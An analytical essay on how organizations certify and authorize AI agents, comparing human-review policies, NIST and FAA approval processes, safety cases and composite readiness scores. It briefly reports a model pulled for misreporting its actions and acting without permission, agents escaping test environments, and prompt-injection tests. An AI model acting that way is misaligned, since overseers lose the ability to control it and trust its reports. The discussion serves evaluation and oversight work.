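An organization with mediocre reviewers might read the announcement and decide that it has to hire better ones. It could also look for an agent whose confident answers are better than those of its current reviewers.

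### The untested reviewer

No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies sent to "human review". Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed reviewers would have a 90% success rate. The 95% confidence applies only to the accepted cases, so the lower bound doesn't account for uncertainty about the reviewers' success rate.

They answer this in part by reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify. For Sonnet 5 the rate is 67.7%, which leaves plenty of room for error. For GPT-5.6-Luna it is 89.0%, so a hospital whose clinicians were right 88% of the time could not rely on that result.

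The assumed accuracy of reviewers also affects how many cases people must review. Across all systems and targets, the policies sent an average of 53.0% of cases to review when reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed accuracy to 80%, the average rose to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to review.

A single accuracy figure for the reviewers may be too high for the cases they review, even if it is correct on average. An oversight policy sends them the cases the agent is unsure about, and many of these will be hard for people too. Suppose the retailer's clerks are right about 90% of ordinary refund requests but only 75% of the ones that agent A hands over. The system's reliability then falls from 92.8% to 88.3%.

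Reviewers may also defer to the agent. If the clerks approved every draft that A sent them, the system would be right 80% of the time, the same as without them, and the retailer would still pay for 50 hours of their work. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They also cite Green (2022), who warned that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't check the work properly.

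An organization can solve this problem by having its own staff review the cases that the policy selects and counting how many they get right. The method allows this, but the study didn't do it. The lower bound then reflects the uncertainty about both the agent and the people. For the retailer, the clerks would need several hours to review a few hundred refund requests, which seems worthwhile to replace the most doubtful number in the calculation.

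### The conditions on the certificate

A certificate for Sonnet 5 based on this study might state that at least 76% of clinical audits like these will end correctly, with 95% confidence. The condition would be that people review the roughly 30% of cases in which Sonnet 5 is least confident and get at least 68% of them right. This is much more useful to a hospital than "72.5% accurate" because it specifies how to use the agent and how accurate the reviewers must be, which the hospital can check with its own staff.

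The certificate doesn't carry over to other work, and Xue and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't meant to. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) covers the other workflow in Scale AI's collection, deciding whether a hospital has to report a safety incident to the authorities. Scale AI lists 5,074 cases for it, based on Minnesota's 29 reportable events. An agent that knows when its kidney audits are doubtful might be confidently wrong about Minnesota's reporting rules, so it would need a new profile. A hospital with different patients or records might need one even for the same audits.

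The result also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the agent's investigation had a defect that the benchmark treats as disqualifying, sometimes even though the verdict was right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, Sonnet 5's review share rose from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 46.9%, which narrowed the gap between them. Their table shows both systems qualifying under this definition, although they write that neither would be deployable. The review share for two of Google's Gemini models rose from about 38% to 100%.

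Both definitions count every failure the same. Missing a kidney injury lowers reliability as much as reporting one that never happened, though the consequences may be very different. READY allows an organization to add a limit on losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The study didn't apply one, and the worst 1% of its 375 test cases would be only about four cases, too few to estimate such losses well.

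The study doesn't report costs in money either. It compares systems by how many cases people review, which leaves out the price of running each agent. A cheap agent that needs people to review 40% of cases could cost less overall than an expensive one that needs them to review 30%.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in certifying each workflow separately. It sells a platform to "build, evaluate, and control" agents, and it also offers agents that it builds and tests to a client's own standards. If every workflow needs its own profile, companies will need a lot of evaluation. To their credit, Chatrath and colleagues published results that complicate their case, including the crude policy that did better than expected, and anyone can check the formula.

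The organization sets the target, and READY provides no way to decide whether it is high enough. Chatrath and colleagues say their method doesn't replace an organization's security, privacy, legal or governance processes. At 76% reliability, 240 of every 1,000 audits end in the wrong verdict, and an assessor could properly certify that result for any hospital that set 76% as its target.

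## The case for a separate decision by an accountable person

A hospital with that certificate still has to decide whether to use the agent, because the same agent with the same test results can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The hospital may accept 240 wrong verdicts in 1,000 if it only wants to know whether kidney injuries are becoming more common and has nobody else to do the audits. That is far too many if it will use the verdicts to choose which doctors to investigate.

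People who want a separate decision argue that evidence alone can't authorize an agent. A test shows roughly what the agent will do. An organization deciding whether to allow that must also consider what it gains, what it could do instead, what the law permits and how much loss it may impose on other people. More testing improves the prediction but doesn't settle those questions.

### A refund agent that is right 99.5% of the time

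Suppose the retailer improves its agent until it scores 99.5%, an error rate of 0.5%. With 10,000 requests a day, that still means 50 wrong refunds a day. If the agent drafts refunds and clerks catch every error, each correction takes about $2 of a clerk's time, or $100 a day in total. If the agent issues the refunds, errors cost about $7,500 a day with the same score, because staff have to trace each payment, deal with the customer and sometimes write off the money, at about $150 per error.

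Drafting has its own cost, because the clerks must read all 10,000 drafts to find the 50 bad ones. At one minute per draft and $25 an hour, the reading costs about $4,170 a day.

| Daily cost | Agent drafts, clerks catch every error | Agent issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading drafts | $4,170 | $0 |
| Putting 50 errors right | $100 | $7,500 |
| Total | $4,270 | $7,500 |

On these figures, the retailer should keep the clerks. If an issued error cost only $60, the second total would fall to $3,000, and letting the agent pay without review would save the retailer money. The two arrangements cost the same when an issued error costs about $85. At the original error cost, if the clerks caught only half of the errors, drafting would cost about $7,970 a day, which is more than having no review.

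The retailer should include the $150 in its scoring formula and use software to find the cheaper arrangement. But even this better score would depend on someone choosing the $150, and part of that choice is about whose losses count. When the agent wrongly refuses a $60 claim, the customer loses $60 and the retailer keeps it. If the retailer counts only its own money, the error looks like a saving, and an agent could improve its score by refusing more valid claims. If the retailer also counts the customer's loss, it has to decide how much of that loss is acceptable in return for lower wages, and it can't find the answer by replaying more old requests.

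The answer also depends on the alternatives. A simple rule, such as refunding any unopened item returned within 30 days, might settle 6,000 of the 10,000 requests without a language model. Clerks would then need about 67 hours a day to read drafts for the other 4,000, instead of 167 hours for all 10,000, and the agent would save much less. The retailer could test the agent for a year without learning this. Cuneo and colleagues ask organizations to name a credible alternative at the start, such as conventional automation or a service that people provide.

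OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a similar choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it tended to push ahead without asking the user for permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the decision and noted that GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so the industry could skip a version without much harm. If the predecessor had been much older, reasonable people might have chosen a restricted release based on the same test results.

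Passing a test also doesn't give an agent legal permission to act. Suppose the retailer's contract with its payment company requires a person to approve every refund above $500. If the agent decided those refunds on its own, the retailer would be in breach even if every decision was correct. A readiness score can include a check that a lawyer has read the contract, as Bousetouane's Compliance score might, but the check only records permission that has to come from outside the test.

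### The three conditions in *AI-GRACE*

Cuneo and colleagues build their method around this separation, so they treat technical support, permission and an accountable acceptance of residual risk as independent conditions. Even if the refund agent works perfectly and breaks no rule, the retailer hasn't authorized it if nobody with the power to commit the retailer's money has agreed to bear the agent's errors. A request for permission to issue refunds, however detailed, doesn't count as permission.

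For technical support, Cuneo and colleagues have assessors rate each thing the deployment needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last rating covers the common mistake of buying software for testing agents and considering testing dealt with, without showing that the software can test this agent or that the agent would pass. Assessors record missing legal permission separately because engineers can't fix it by improving the product. Assessors also may not let revenue offset it.

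The invented bank shows how the three conditions work together. It wants an assistant that explains bills and arranges payments. Its login and payment systems already work, but nobody has shown that they work with the assistant, and the bank has no tests for the assistant's behavior. The bank therefore authorizes engineers to build and evaluate the assistant but not to deploy it. If the bank closes these gaps and later approves deployment, customers will still have to approve every payment. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish the bank's authorization from any consent it needs from the people affected, so the bank can't accept a risk on a customer's behalf by signing its own form.

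The bank must also show that the assistant is worth having. Compared with the existing service, the quality of answers must not fall, customers must need fewer interactions, and the total cost of each resolved request must not rise. A safe assistant could fail all of these requirements. It could also meet them and still receive less authority than its tests would support, because Cuneo and colleagues allow an organization to authorize less than is technically possible. They don't let a risk score mechanically determine how independently an agent may act.

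Nobody has tested the method yet. Cuneo and colleagues suggest comparing it with ordinary practice on matched cases, with independent reviewers looking for missed requirements. They would count a justified refusal as a useful result. Counting only successful launches would favor whichever method approved the most agents.

### How US agencies authorize a system

The US government has a much more established version of the separate decision. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the current process, which descends from the accreditation rules of the 1970s and 1980s. One of its seven steps is "Authorize". According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* website, the purpose of this step is to provide accountability by requiring a senior official to determine whether the security and privacy risk of operating the system is acceptable.

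The official works from an authorization package. NIST defines its minimum contents, which for the refund agent might look like this:

| Document | What it might contain for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | What the agent does and the main risks |
| Security plan | Who can reach the payment tool, and how the retailer restricts it |
| Privacy plan | Which customer records the agent reads, and how long it keeps them |
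| Assessments of the security and privacy controls | What testers found when they tried the restrictions |
| Plan of action and milestones | Known weaknesses, with dates for fixing them |

This minimum includes any relevant plan for repairs but no overall score. Officials can therefore expect to see systems with known defects, and must judge which defects the agency can accept until they are repaired. That judgment is hard to reduce to a pass mark. An agency might tolerate a missing log for two months in a system that only displays opening hours, but not for a day in one that pays benefits.

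The official also has to consider risks to people outside the agency. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the Chief Information Officer decides whether to accept the risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation. A patient whose records could leak has no say in that decision, so the process makes a named official answerable for considering the risk to the patient.

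The framework allows four kinds of decision, which the software company Rise8 reproduces in Rise8's *Policy* page:

- An authorization to operate lets the system run, because the official finds the risk acceptable.
- A common control authorization approves a safeguard that several systems share, such as an agency's login service.
- An authorization to use lets one organization rely on another's authorization package, for a system that a federal body has already authorized.
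- A denial keeps the system out of use.

The authorization to use is a good model for a company that buys an agent from a vendor. The customer organization doesn't repeat all the tests, but it makes its own decision. The retailer could likewise accept a vendor's test results and still refuse to connect the agent to its payment tool.

The federal step covers only security and privacy, but a secure agent that protects private data can still pay the wrong refunds. An organization that used the process for an AI agent would therefore also need evidence about the quality of the agent's decisions, such as a READY profile.

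### Three approvals in aviation

Saparning compares the AI Deployment Authorisation certificate with an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. But an airline can't start flying passengers with that certificate alone. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves three different things:

- A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft model.
- An airworthiness certificate approves one aircraft, which must match the approved design and be in a condition to fly safely.
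- An operating certificate approves the airline, and the specifications that come with it state what kinds of flying the airline may do and with which aircraft.

An aircraft with a sound design can still have incorrectly installed parts, and an airline can put untrained pilots in a sound aircraft. For the refund agent, the design corresponds to the vendor's product, the individual aircraft to the copy that the retailer has connected to its own orders and payment tool, and the airline to the retailer, with its clerks, limits and night shift. A vendor's benchmark result is mostly evidence about the product.

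The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service shows how the approvals work together. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. When it lifted the order in November 2020, it required design changes and kept for itself the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built MAX aircraft. It also had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training. Fixing the design was therefore not enough to put an airline's MAX back in service.

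The MAX had also received all three kinds of approval before the crashes. Dividing a decision helps only if the people responsible for each part find its problems. And the FAA is a regulator with legal power over Boeing and the airlines, while the retailer would usually have to play all three roles itself or trust its vendor with one.

### Safety cases

An accountable official needs evidence in a form that supports judgment. Many safety-critical industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

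The retailer's main claim might be that the agent can issue refunds of up to $100 without unacceptable loss to the retailer or its customers. Four smaller claims could support it:

- The agent decides almost all ordinary requests correctly. The evidence is its 99.5% success rate on old requests.
- No single error is large, and the total is limited. The evidence is a test in which the payment tool refused refunds above $100 and stopped at the daily limit.
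- Fraudsters can't exploit the agent for long. The evidence is a series of simulated attacks and an alarm that responds to unusual numbers of refunds.
- Customers can get a wrongful refusal corrected. The evidence is a record of how quickly staff answer appeals.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the simulated attacks used only last year's scams. The claim about fraud is now doubtful, and so is the main claim, although the 99.5% is as accurate as before. Because the reviewer can see what went wrong, they can ask for new attacks or a lower daily limit. Turning the argument into a number would not make it any firmer. If the retailer gave each of the four claims a 95% chance of being true and multiplied them, the result would be 81%, assuming the claims are independent, but the four 95% figures would be somebody's opinions.

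Safety cases can also be flawed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. People who write safety cases usually want approval, and a long document can make a weak assumption hard to find.

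*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk isn't unacceptable, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on those systems, such as the retailer, though the retailer could write a safety case anyway.

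OpenAI took up the idea after several of its agents escaped their test environments, including in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

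OpenAI's guidelines include a remedy for one-sided safety cases. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes safety in performance reviews.

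Bu reports that software also pauses the affected training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set blocking thresholds for models that recognize when someone is testing them. In both cases, a measurement can stop a run, but starting one requires an argument and the agreement of several people.

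Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. That criticism is fair for any list, because a team can finish every item and still miss a danger that nobody wrote down. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

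Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. The capabilities report used to be called the "Preparedness Scorecard", but even then people read it before making the decision themselves.

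### Authorization by rule

Supporters of an automatic gate can answer all of this as Saparning's scheme suggests, by saying that whoever set the threshold has already accepted the risk. This reply also works inside a company. If the head of customer operations signs a rule that any version scoring at least 99.5% may go live, that person has weighed the benefits, the alternatives, the law and the likely losses for every version the rule covers, including one that the software releases overnight.

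Automatic approval is right for many decisions. When someone buys groceries with a credit card, software applies the bank's limits and fraud checks in a second or two, without a bank employee's involvement. This works because purchases resemble one another, the bank has seen millions of them, and it can usually reverse a wrongful charge. A human approver would add delay and probably more mistakes.

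The retailer could write a similar rule for minor updates. A new version may replace the old one without a meeting if it scores at least 99.5%, changes only the wording of the agent's replies, keeps the same tools and limits, and engineers can restore the old version within an hour. If a bad version got 5% of requests wrong, it would make about 21 errors in the roughly 417 requests it handled in an hour, which would cost about $3,100 at $150 each. The head of customer operations can reasonably accept that loss in advance to avoid hundreds of meetings a year.

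The rule stops working when a release differs from the cases its author had in mind. Suppose engineers give the agent a new tool that changes which bank account receives a refund. The old test requests never involved such a change, so the agent might still score 99.5%. The person who signed the rule accepted the risk of occasional wrong refunds, but not the risk that a thief could redirect correct ones, so it would be strange to say that this person had authorized the new tool.

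Even a release that looks routine can cause irreversible harm. Engineers can restore an old version of the agent in an hour, but if the new version has emailed customer records to strangers, they can't undo the disclosure. The loss from one bad hour has no obvious limit, and a manager can't sensibly accept such a loss in advance for every future release without being able to estimate it.

A rule can also give the wrong result when applied to each agent separately. If the retailer had thirty agents, each with 10,000 requests a day and an error rate of 0.5%, all thirty would pass, but together they would make 1,500 errors a day, costing $225,000 at $150 each. Cuneo and colleagues warn that agents with shared dependencies, combined permissions or failures that tend to occur together may need a joint assessment.

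The retailer can handle much of this by writing the limits into the rule. Software can compare the new version's tools and permissions with the old ones and send any difference to a person. It is less likely to detect that a court has reinterpreted refund law or that criminals have found a new scam, since neither changes the agent's files. The federal process addresses this by keeping an official involved. According to the extracts from Rise8, an agency can move to near real-time authorization only after a complete initial review and with a monitoring program in place. Automation then gives the official current information, and the official decides whether the risk is still acceptable.

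Rules for stopping an agent need less justification than rules for starting one, because an unnecessary stop usually only causes a delay. A retailer can pay refunds a day late, but a hospital that relies on an agent to pass urgent test results to doctors may not be able to wait an hour. Before the hospital installs an automatic stop, someone on its staff has to decide who will deliver the results when the agent is off.

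## What is lost when several measurements become one number

A manager who approves a rule to release every agent above a certain score also relies on whoever chose the scoring formula. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same two agents differently, even when applied to the same test results.

Combining several measurements into one number can allow compensation, where a high result on one dimension offsets a low result on another. This is often fair. A student who is weak in history and strong in chemistry may deserve the same average as one who is decent at both. Compensation makes less sense in a driving test, because perfect steering doesn't make up for being unable to brake.

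### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose the retailer tests two more refund agents, again called A and B, on four dimensions. One of these, tool safety, measures how well an agent follows the rules when it uses the payment tool.

| Dimension | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 78 |
| Policy knowledge | 95 | 80 |
| Conversation | 95 | 82 |
| Tool safety | 40 | 80 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root. The minimum rule uses only the lowest score.

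| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81.25 | 80 | A |
| Geometric mean | 76.5 | 80.0 | B |
| Minimum | 40 | 78 | B |

These rules are points on a single scale. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, give the general formula, which for n equally weighted scores is:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

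With p = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The lower p is, the more the weakest score counts. The ranking of A and B reverses at a p of about 0.7, and the retailer has no basis in the test results for choosing a p above or below that value.

The geometric mean in Bousetouane's index still lets high scores offset a much lower one. The next table shows how low one score can be while the index still reaches each default threshold, if the other three scores are 100, the weights are equal and no hard block applies.

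| Rule | Fourth score needed for 65 | Fourth score needed for 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 17.9 | 52.2 |
| Minimum | 65 | 85 |

An agent could therefore reach the top band, "Ready", with a Governance score of 52.2. Adding dimensions reduces the effect of each one on the overall score. With eight equally weighted dimensions, an agent with seven perfect scores needs only 3.2 on the eighth for an overall score of 65, and 27.2 for 85. An organization that adds tests to be thorough makes each of them easier to neglect, unless it also raises the threshold.

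The geometric mean does give engineers a better reason to fix a weakness. Raising A's tool safety from 40 to 50 adds 2.5 points to its arithmetic mean, the same as raising two of its other scores from 95 to 100. With the geometric mean, the tool safety improvement adds 4.4 points and the other two together add only 2.0. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, makes the same argument.

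### Weights and thresholds as judgments about harm

The OECD guide calls weights "essentially value judgements". People usually choose them to express how important each measurement is, but in both kinds of mean, the weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss of another. Even in an arithmetic mean with equal weights, one more point for conversation makes up for one less point for tool safety. A retailer that would never accept that trade shouldn't use the formula.

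A small change in the weights can also reverse the ranking. Suppose tool safety has weight w and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. A's arithmetic mean is then 95 − 55w, and B's is 80 for any w. A ranks higher only when w is below about 27.3%, so it leads at equal weights of 25% but trails B if tool safety has a weight of 28%.

In one method in the OECD guide, experts each divide 100 points among the measurements, and their average allocations become the weights. Tool safety might get 40 points from the retailer's security staff but only 10 from its sales staff, so the retailer would have decided between A and B when it chose whom to ask. The OECD says that ordinary voters are the right "experts" to set the top-level weights in an index that combines economic, social and environmental goals. By that reasoning, the retailer's customers should have some say in how much a wrongful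 refusal counts.

Even a plain success rate is weighted by the mix of test cases someone chose. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark with mostly safe items favors a permissive model, and one with mostly unsafe items favors a cautious model. Suppose a permissive refund agent approves 99% of valid claims and stops 60% of fraudulent ones, while a cautious agent approves 93% and stops 95%. If 5% of the test claims are fraudulent, the permissive agent scores higher, 97% to 93%. If half are fraudulent, the cautious agent scores higher, 94% to 79.5%.

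Setting a threshold also requires judging how much risk of harm the benefit is worth. Suppose a sound agent would save the retailer $1,000 a day and an unsound one would cost it $9,000 a day. Releasing the agent then saves money on average only if the chance that it is unsound is below 10%. If an unsound agent would cost only $1,000 a day, the retailer could accept a chance of up to 50% and set a much lower threshold. Someone also has to find out which score corresponds to a 10% risk, because a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance that the agent is sound.

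A threshold is also specific to the formula that combines the measurements. With a threshold of 78, A passes under the arithmetic mean but fails under the geometric mean. A team that changes the formula but keeps the old threshold has changed its safety standard, perhaps without noticing.

### How much the choice of formula matters

The OECD tested different formulas on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure of countries' technology, using data for 23 countries. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and an arithmetic mean, and second when the weights came from people's judgments about pairs of measurements. Changing the combining rule made a bigger difference. With equal weights and a geometric mean, Korea ranked 16th, because it had many patents but very low scores on royalties and the spread of the Internet, which pull a geometric mean down more.

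The top and bottom of the table were much more stable. Finland, the United States and Sweden took the first three places under both means, and the same five countries took the last five. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) similarly reports that changes in its weights and combining rule mattered for a few countries, mainly in the middle ranks. This is only slightly reassuring for a release gate, because rejecting a terrible agent doesn't require a precise formula, and the difficult decisions concern agents close to the threshold.

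Some indices produce rankings that hardly depend on the formula. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how well governments have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, found a correlation of 0.982 between its rankings under the arithmetic and geometric means. Governments moved by about one place on average. Noise was a larger problem, because repeated scores for the same government had a standard deviation of 4.39 points. If readiness scores for agents were equally noisy, A's lead of 1.25 points under the arithmetic mean would be very weak evidence that A is more ready than B.

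The formula matters most when an agent's scores are uneven. A weighted mean lies between the lowest and highest scores, so B's total stays between 78 and 82 under any weights, while A's could be anywhere from 40 to 95. An assessor could recompute the verdict under every weighting a reasonable person might defend. If the verdict changes, whoever approves the release should know that the approval depends on the weights; otherwise, the weights don't need debate. The OECD recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis and says that few indices had included it.

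da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 13 methods on ten invented countries and found that the averaging rules mostly agreed with one another, with correlations as high as 0.98. A family of methods that compares countries in pairs or applies vetoes agreed with the averages much less, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.60. One country scored zero on both environmental measures, yet its arithmetic mean of 0.47 beat the 0.44 of a country that scored above zero on everything. A veto on very low environmental scores would have excluded it. The researchers designed the data to include such extremes, so real indices may disagree less. Still, replacing one kind of average with another is usually a smaller change than adding a veto.

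The stated weights can also be a poor guide to what affects a score most. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes measuring each variable's actual influence on an index, and Bousetouane's trial shows why this is useful. Across its 12 agent configurations, Evaluation scores ranged from 2 to 99 and Compliance scores from 55 to 92. The index weights its four dimensions equally, but going from the lowest to the highest Evaluation score multiplies it by about 2.7, while going from the lowest to the highest Compliance score multiplies it by only 1.14. A manager who relied on the weights would greatly overestimate how much Compliance had affected the results.

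### A sample scorecard with 92 points

AI Agent Certify's *Certify AI agents against what they are approved to do* includes a sample scorecard for an agent that reviews claims. The agent has a behavioral score of 92 out of 100, with 96% for following policy and "Passed" for data boundaries. A nearby panel lists five results from a set of 128 tests. The agent failed two tests that the company rates as critical. One involved malicious instructions in a customer's note, and the other involved keeping customers' data apart.

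This is marketing material, not a report on a real deployment, and the two panels may not describe the same test run. AI Agent Certify also lists "Blocked" as a possible outcome, so it might well not certify such an agent. The sample is useful mainly because it looks ordinary. If the score were the share of tests passed, an agent could fail 10 of the 128 tests and still get 92. The two critical failures would lower the score by 1.6 points, as much as two trivial ones.

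The summary line for data boundaries is also misleading because it shows a pass, even though the agent mixed up customers' data in one of the critical tests. A reader who distrusted the 92 and checked the summary beneath it would still not learn about this failure.

### What hard blocks repair

Supporters of readiness scores have a good answer to much of this. If the retailer treats any breach in the use of the payment tool as a hard block, A's 95s can't get it released, whichever mean the retailer uses. Saparning's separate thresholds have a similar effect. Published sub-scores also help. Anyone who sees 95, 95, 95 and 40 will ask about the 40. Two of Bousetouane's configurations tied at 80 and then had opposite outcomes in a later test, but their sub-scores were quite different.

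A hard block catches only the defects that someone thought to specify, and once an agent clears it, high scores can again offset a low one. Suppose the retailer blocks any agent that scores below 60 on tool safety. An agent that scores 59 there and 95 on the other three tests can't go live. If it scores 61 instead, its geometric mean is 85.0, just enough for "Ready". Two points on one test move it from the lowest band to the highest, although the payment tool is hardly any safer. The retailer could soften this jump by requiring a person to approve every payment if the agent's tool safety score is below a second threshold, such as 80.

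The sub-score behind a hard block may itself be an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They left safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, which is sensible. But their safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale:

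Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

Rabanser and colleagues assign a severity of 0.25 to a minor violation, 0.5 to a medium one and 1 to a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of them. A retailer that required a score of at least 0.98 would approve both. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately. These figures distinguish the two agents, so the retailer should set a limit on each.

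The retailer's choice of safety test also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how three safety scores ranked the same 18 models and found that the rankings disagreed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings. This is partly because the tests cover different dangers. An agent that refuses harmful requests, for example, may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email. A hard block on "low safety" therefore means little unless it specifies which danger the test covers.

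Hard blocks also stop some good agents. If the retailer has 20 hard blocks, each with an independent 2% chance of stopping a sound release by mistake, about a third of sound releases will fail at least one. Averages have the advantage of smoothing out such errors. A team that gets many false alarms will probably start asking for exceptions, so the retailer should reserve hard blocks for defects that are both serious and easy to establish.

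### What the total still adds

The total matters less when there are good hard blocks and published sub-scores, but it can still help identify an agent that is mediocre at everything. An agent that scores 61 on all four dimensions clears a floor of 60 on each, but its total of 61 is below the review threshold of 65. The retailer may reasonably think that four weaknesses of this size are worse than one.

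A total is also useful for ranking. A retailer considering 12 vendors' agents can use it to pick three for closer study. A slightly wrong ranking would do little harm at that stage, but even the best of the 12 may be unfit to issue refunds.

Engineers can use the total to track successive versions, but they need the figure before any cap, which Bousetouane calls the gauge, and they also have to watch the sub-scores. Suppose one version scores 80, 80, 80 and 60, and the next scores 95, 95, 90 and 45, where the last number is tool safety. The geometric mean rises from 74.4 to 77.8 while the payment tool becomes much less safe. An automatic alert for any sub-score that falls by more than a few points would catch this.

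The arithmetic mean may be better for measuring early prototypes, because a single zero makes a pure geometric mean zero, however much the other scores improve. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* defends the arithmetic mean on similar grounds, arguing that letting high scores offset low ones remains vital for describing the early stages of a new field. A formula that works well for tracking a team's progress can therefore be a bad one for deciding whether to release its agent.

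The last use is communication. The OECD lists this among the main advantages of composite indicators because people find one figure easier to interpret than many, but it warns that such a figure can disguise serious failings and recommends using it to start a discussion. A total saves a reader almost no time when there is a single agent with four sub-scores. For 30 agents with 12 measurements each, totals replace 360 figures with 30, and a head of customer operations can see which agents to ask about first.

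## How well test results predict failure in production

A score must be more accurate to decide which agents may issue refunds than to decide which ones to ask about first. High-scoring agents have to fail less often with real customers than low-scoring ones, and someone has to know by how much.

Bousetouane tested whether the ProofAgent Index predicts failure and reported a nearly perfect result. The published scores don't support all of the paper's conclusions, and the trial involved no real customers.

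### The ProofAgent trial

Bousetouane built 12 agent configurations, one for each combination of two fields (healthcare and finance), three language models (weak, middling and strong) and two sets of surrounding material. The thin set had weak instructions, loosely described tools and few safeguards. The full set improved all three and added evidence about governance.

Each configuration then faced two rounds of "traps", conversation turns designed to make it fail. Its score on the index came from the first, a development round of 25 turns. The second, the exam, had 10 turns with different traps. A configuration failed the exam if it made an error serious enough to block release, or more errors than its risk level allowed. Eight configurations failed and four passed.

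The reported AUC is 0.98. The index correctly ordered 31 of the 32 pairs of a failing and a passing configuration and tied on the other, which counts as half. In the tied pair, a healthcare agent that failed (weak model, Evaluation score 52.04) and a finance agent that passed (middling model, Evaluation score 96) both scored 80.00 on the index.

That gap suggests that Evaluation might have predicted the exam results by itself. Bousetouane reports that it did much worse than the full index, but the paper also publishes all 12 sets of scores, so anyone can redo the calculation:

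| Predictor | AUC in the paper | AUC recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of Evaluation and Context | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean of all four scores | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Every failing configuration scored 52.04 or less on Evaluation, and every passing one scored 96 or more. Evaluation alone was therefore enough to separate them, and adding the other dimensions made the prediction slightly worse. The failing healthcare agent scored 92, 92 and 93 on those dimensions, which raised its total to 80.

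The cap didn't change any score, so it can't have raised the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98. Rounding may explain the difference. Before rounding, the failing agent scores 80.002 and the passing one 79.997, so the index ranks them in the wrong order and its AUC is 0.97, with or without the cap. After rounding, the two agents tie and the AUC is 0.98. The 52.04 is the only Evaluation score in the table with decimals. If it had been 52, the failing agent would have scored 79.99 and the index would have separated every pass from every failure. Twelve configurations are far too few to rank predictors that differ by so little.

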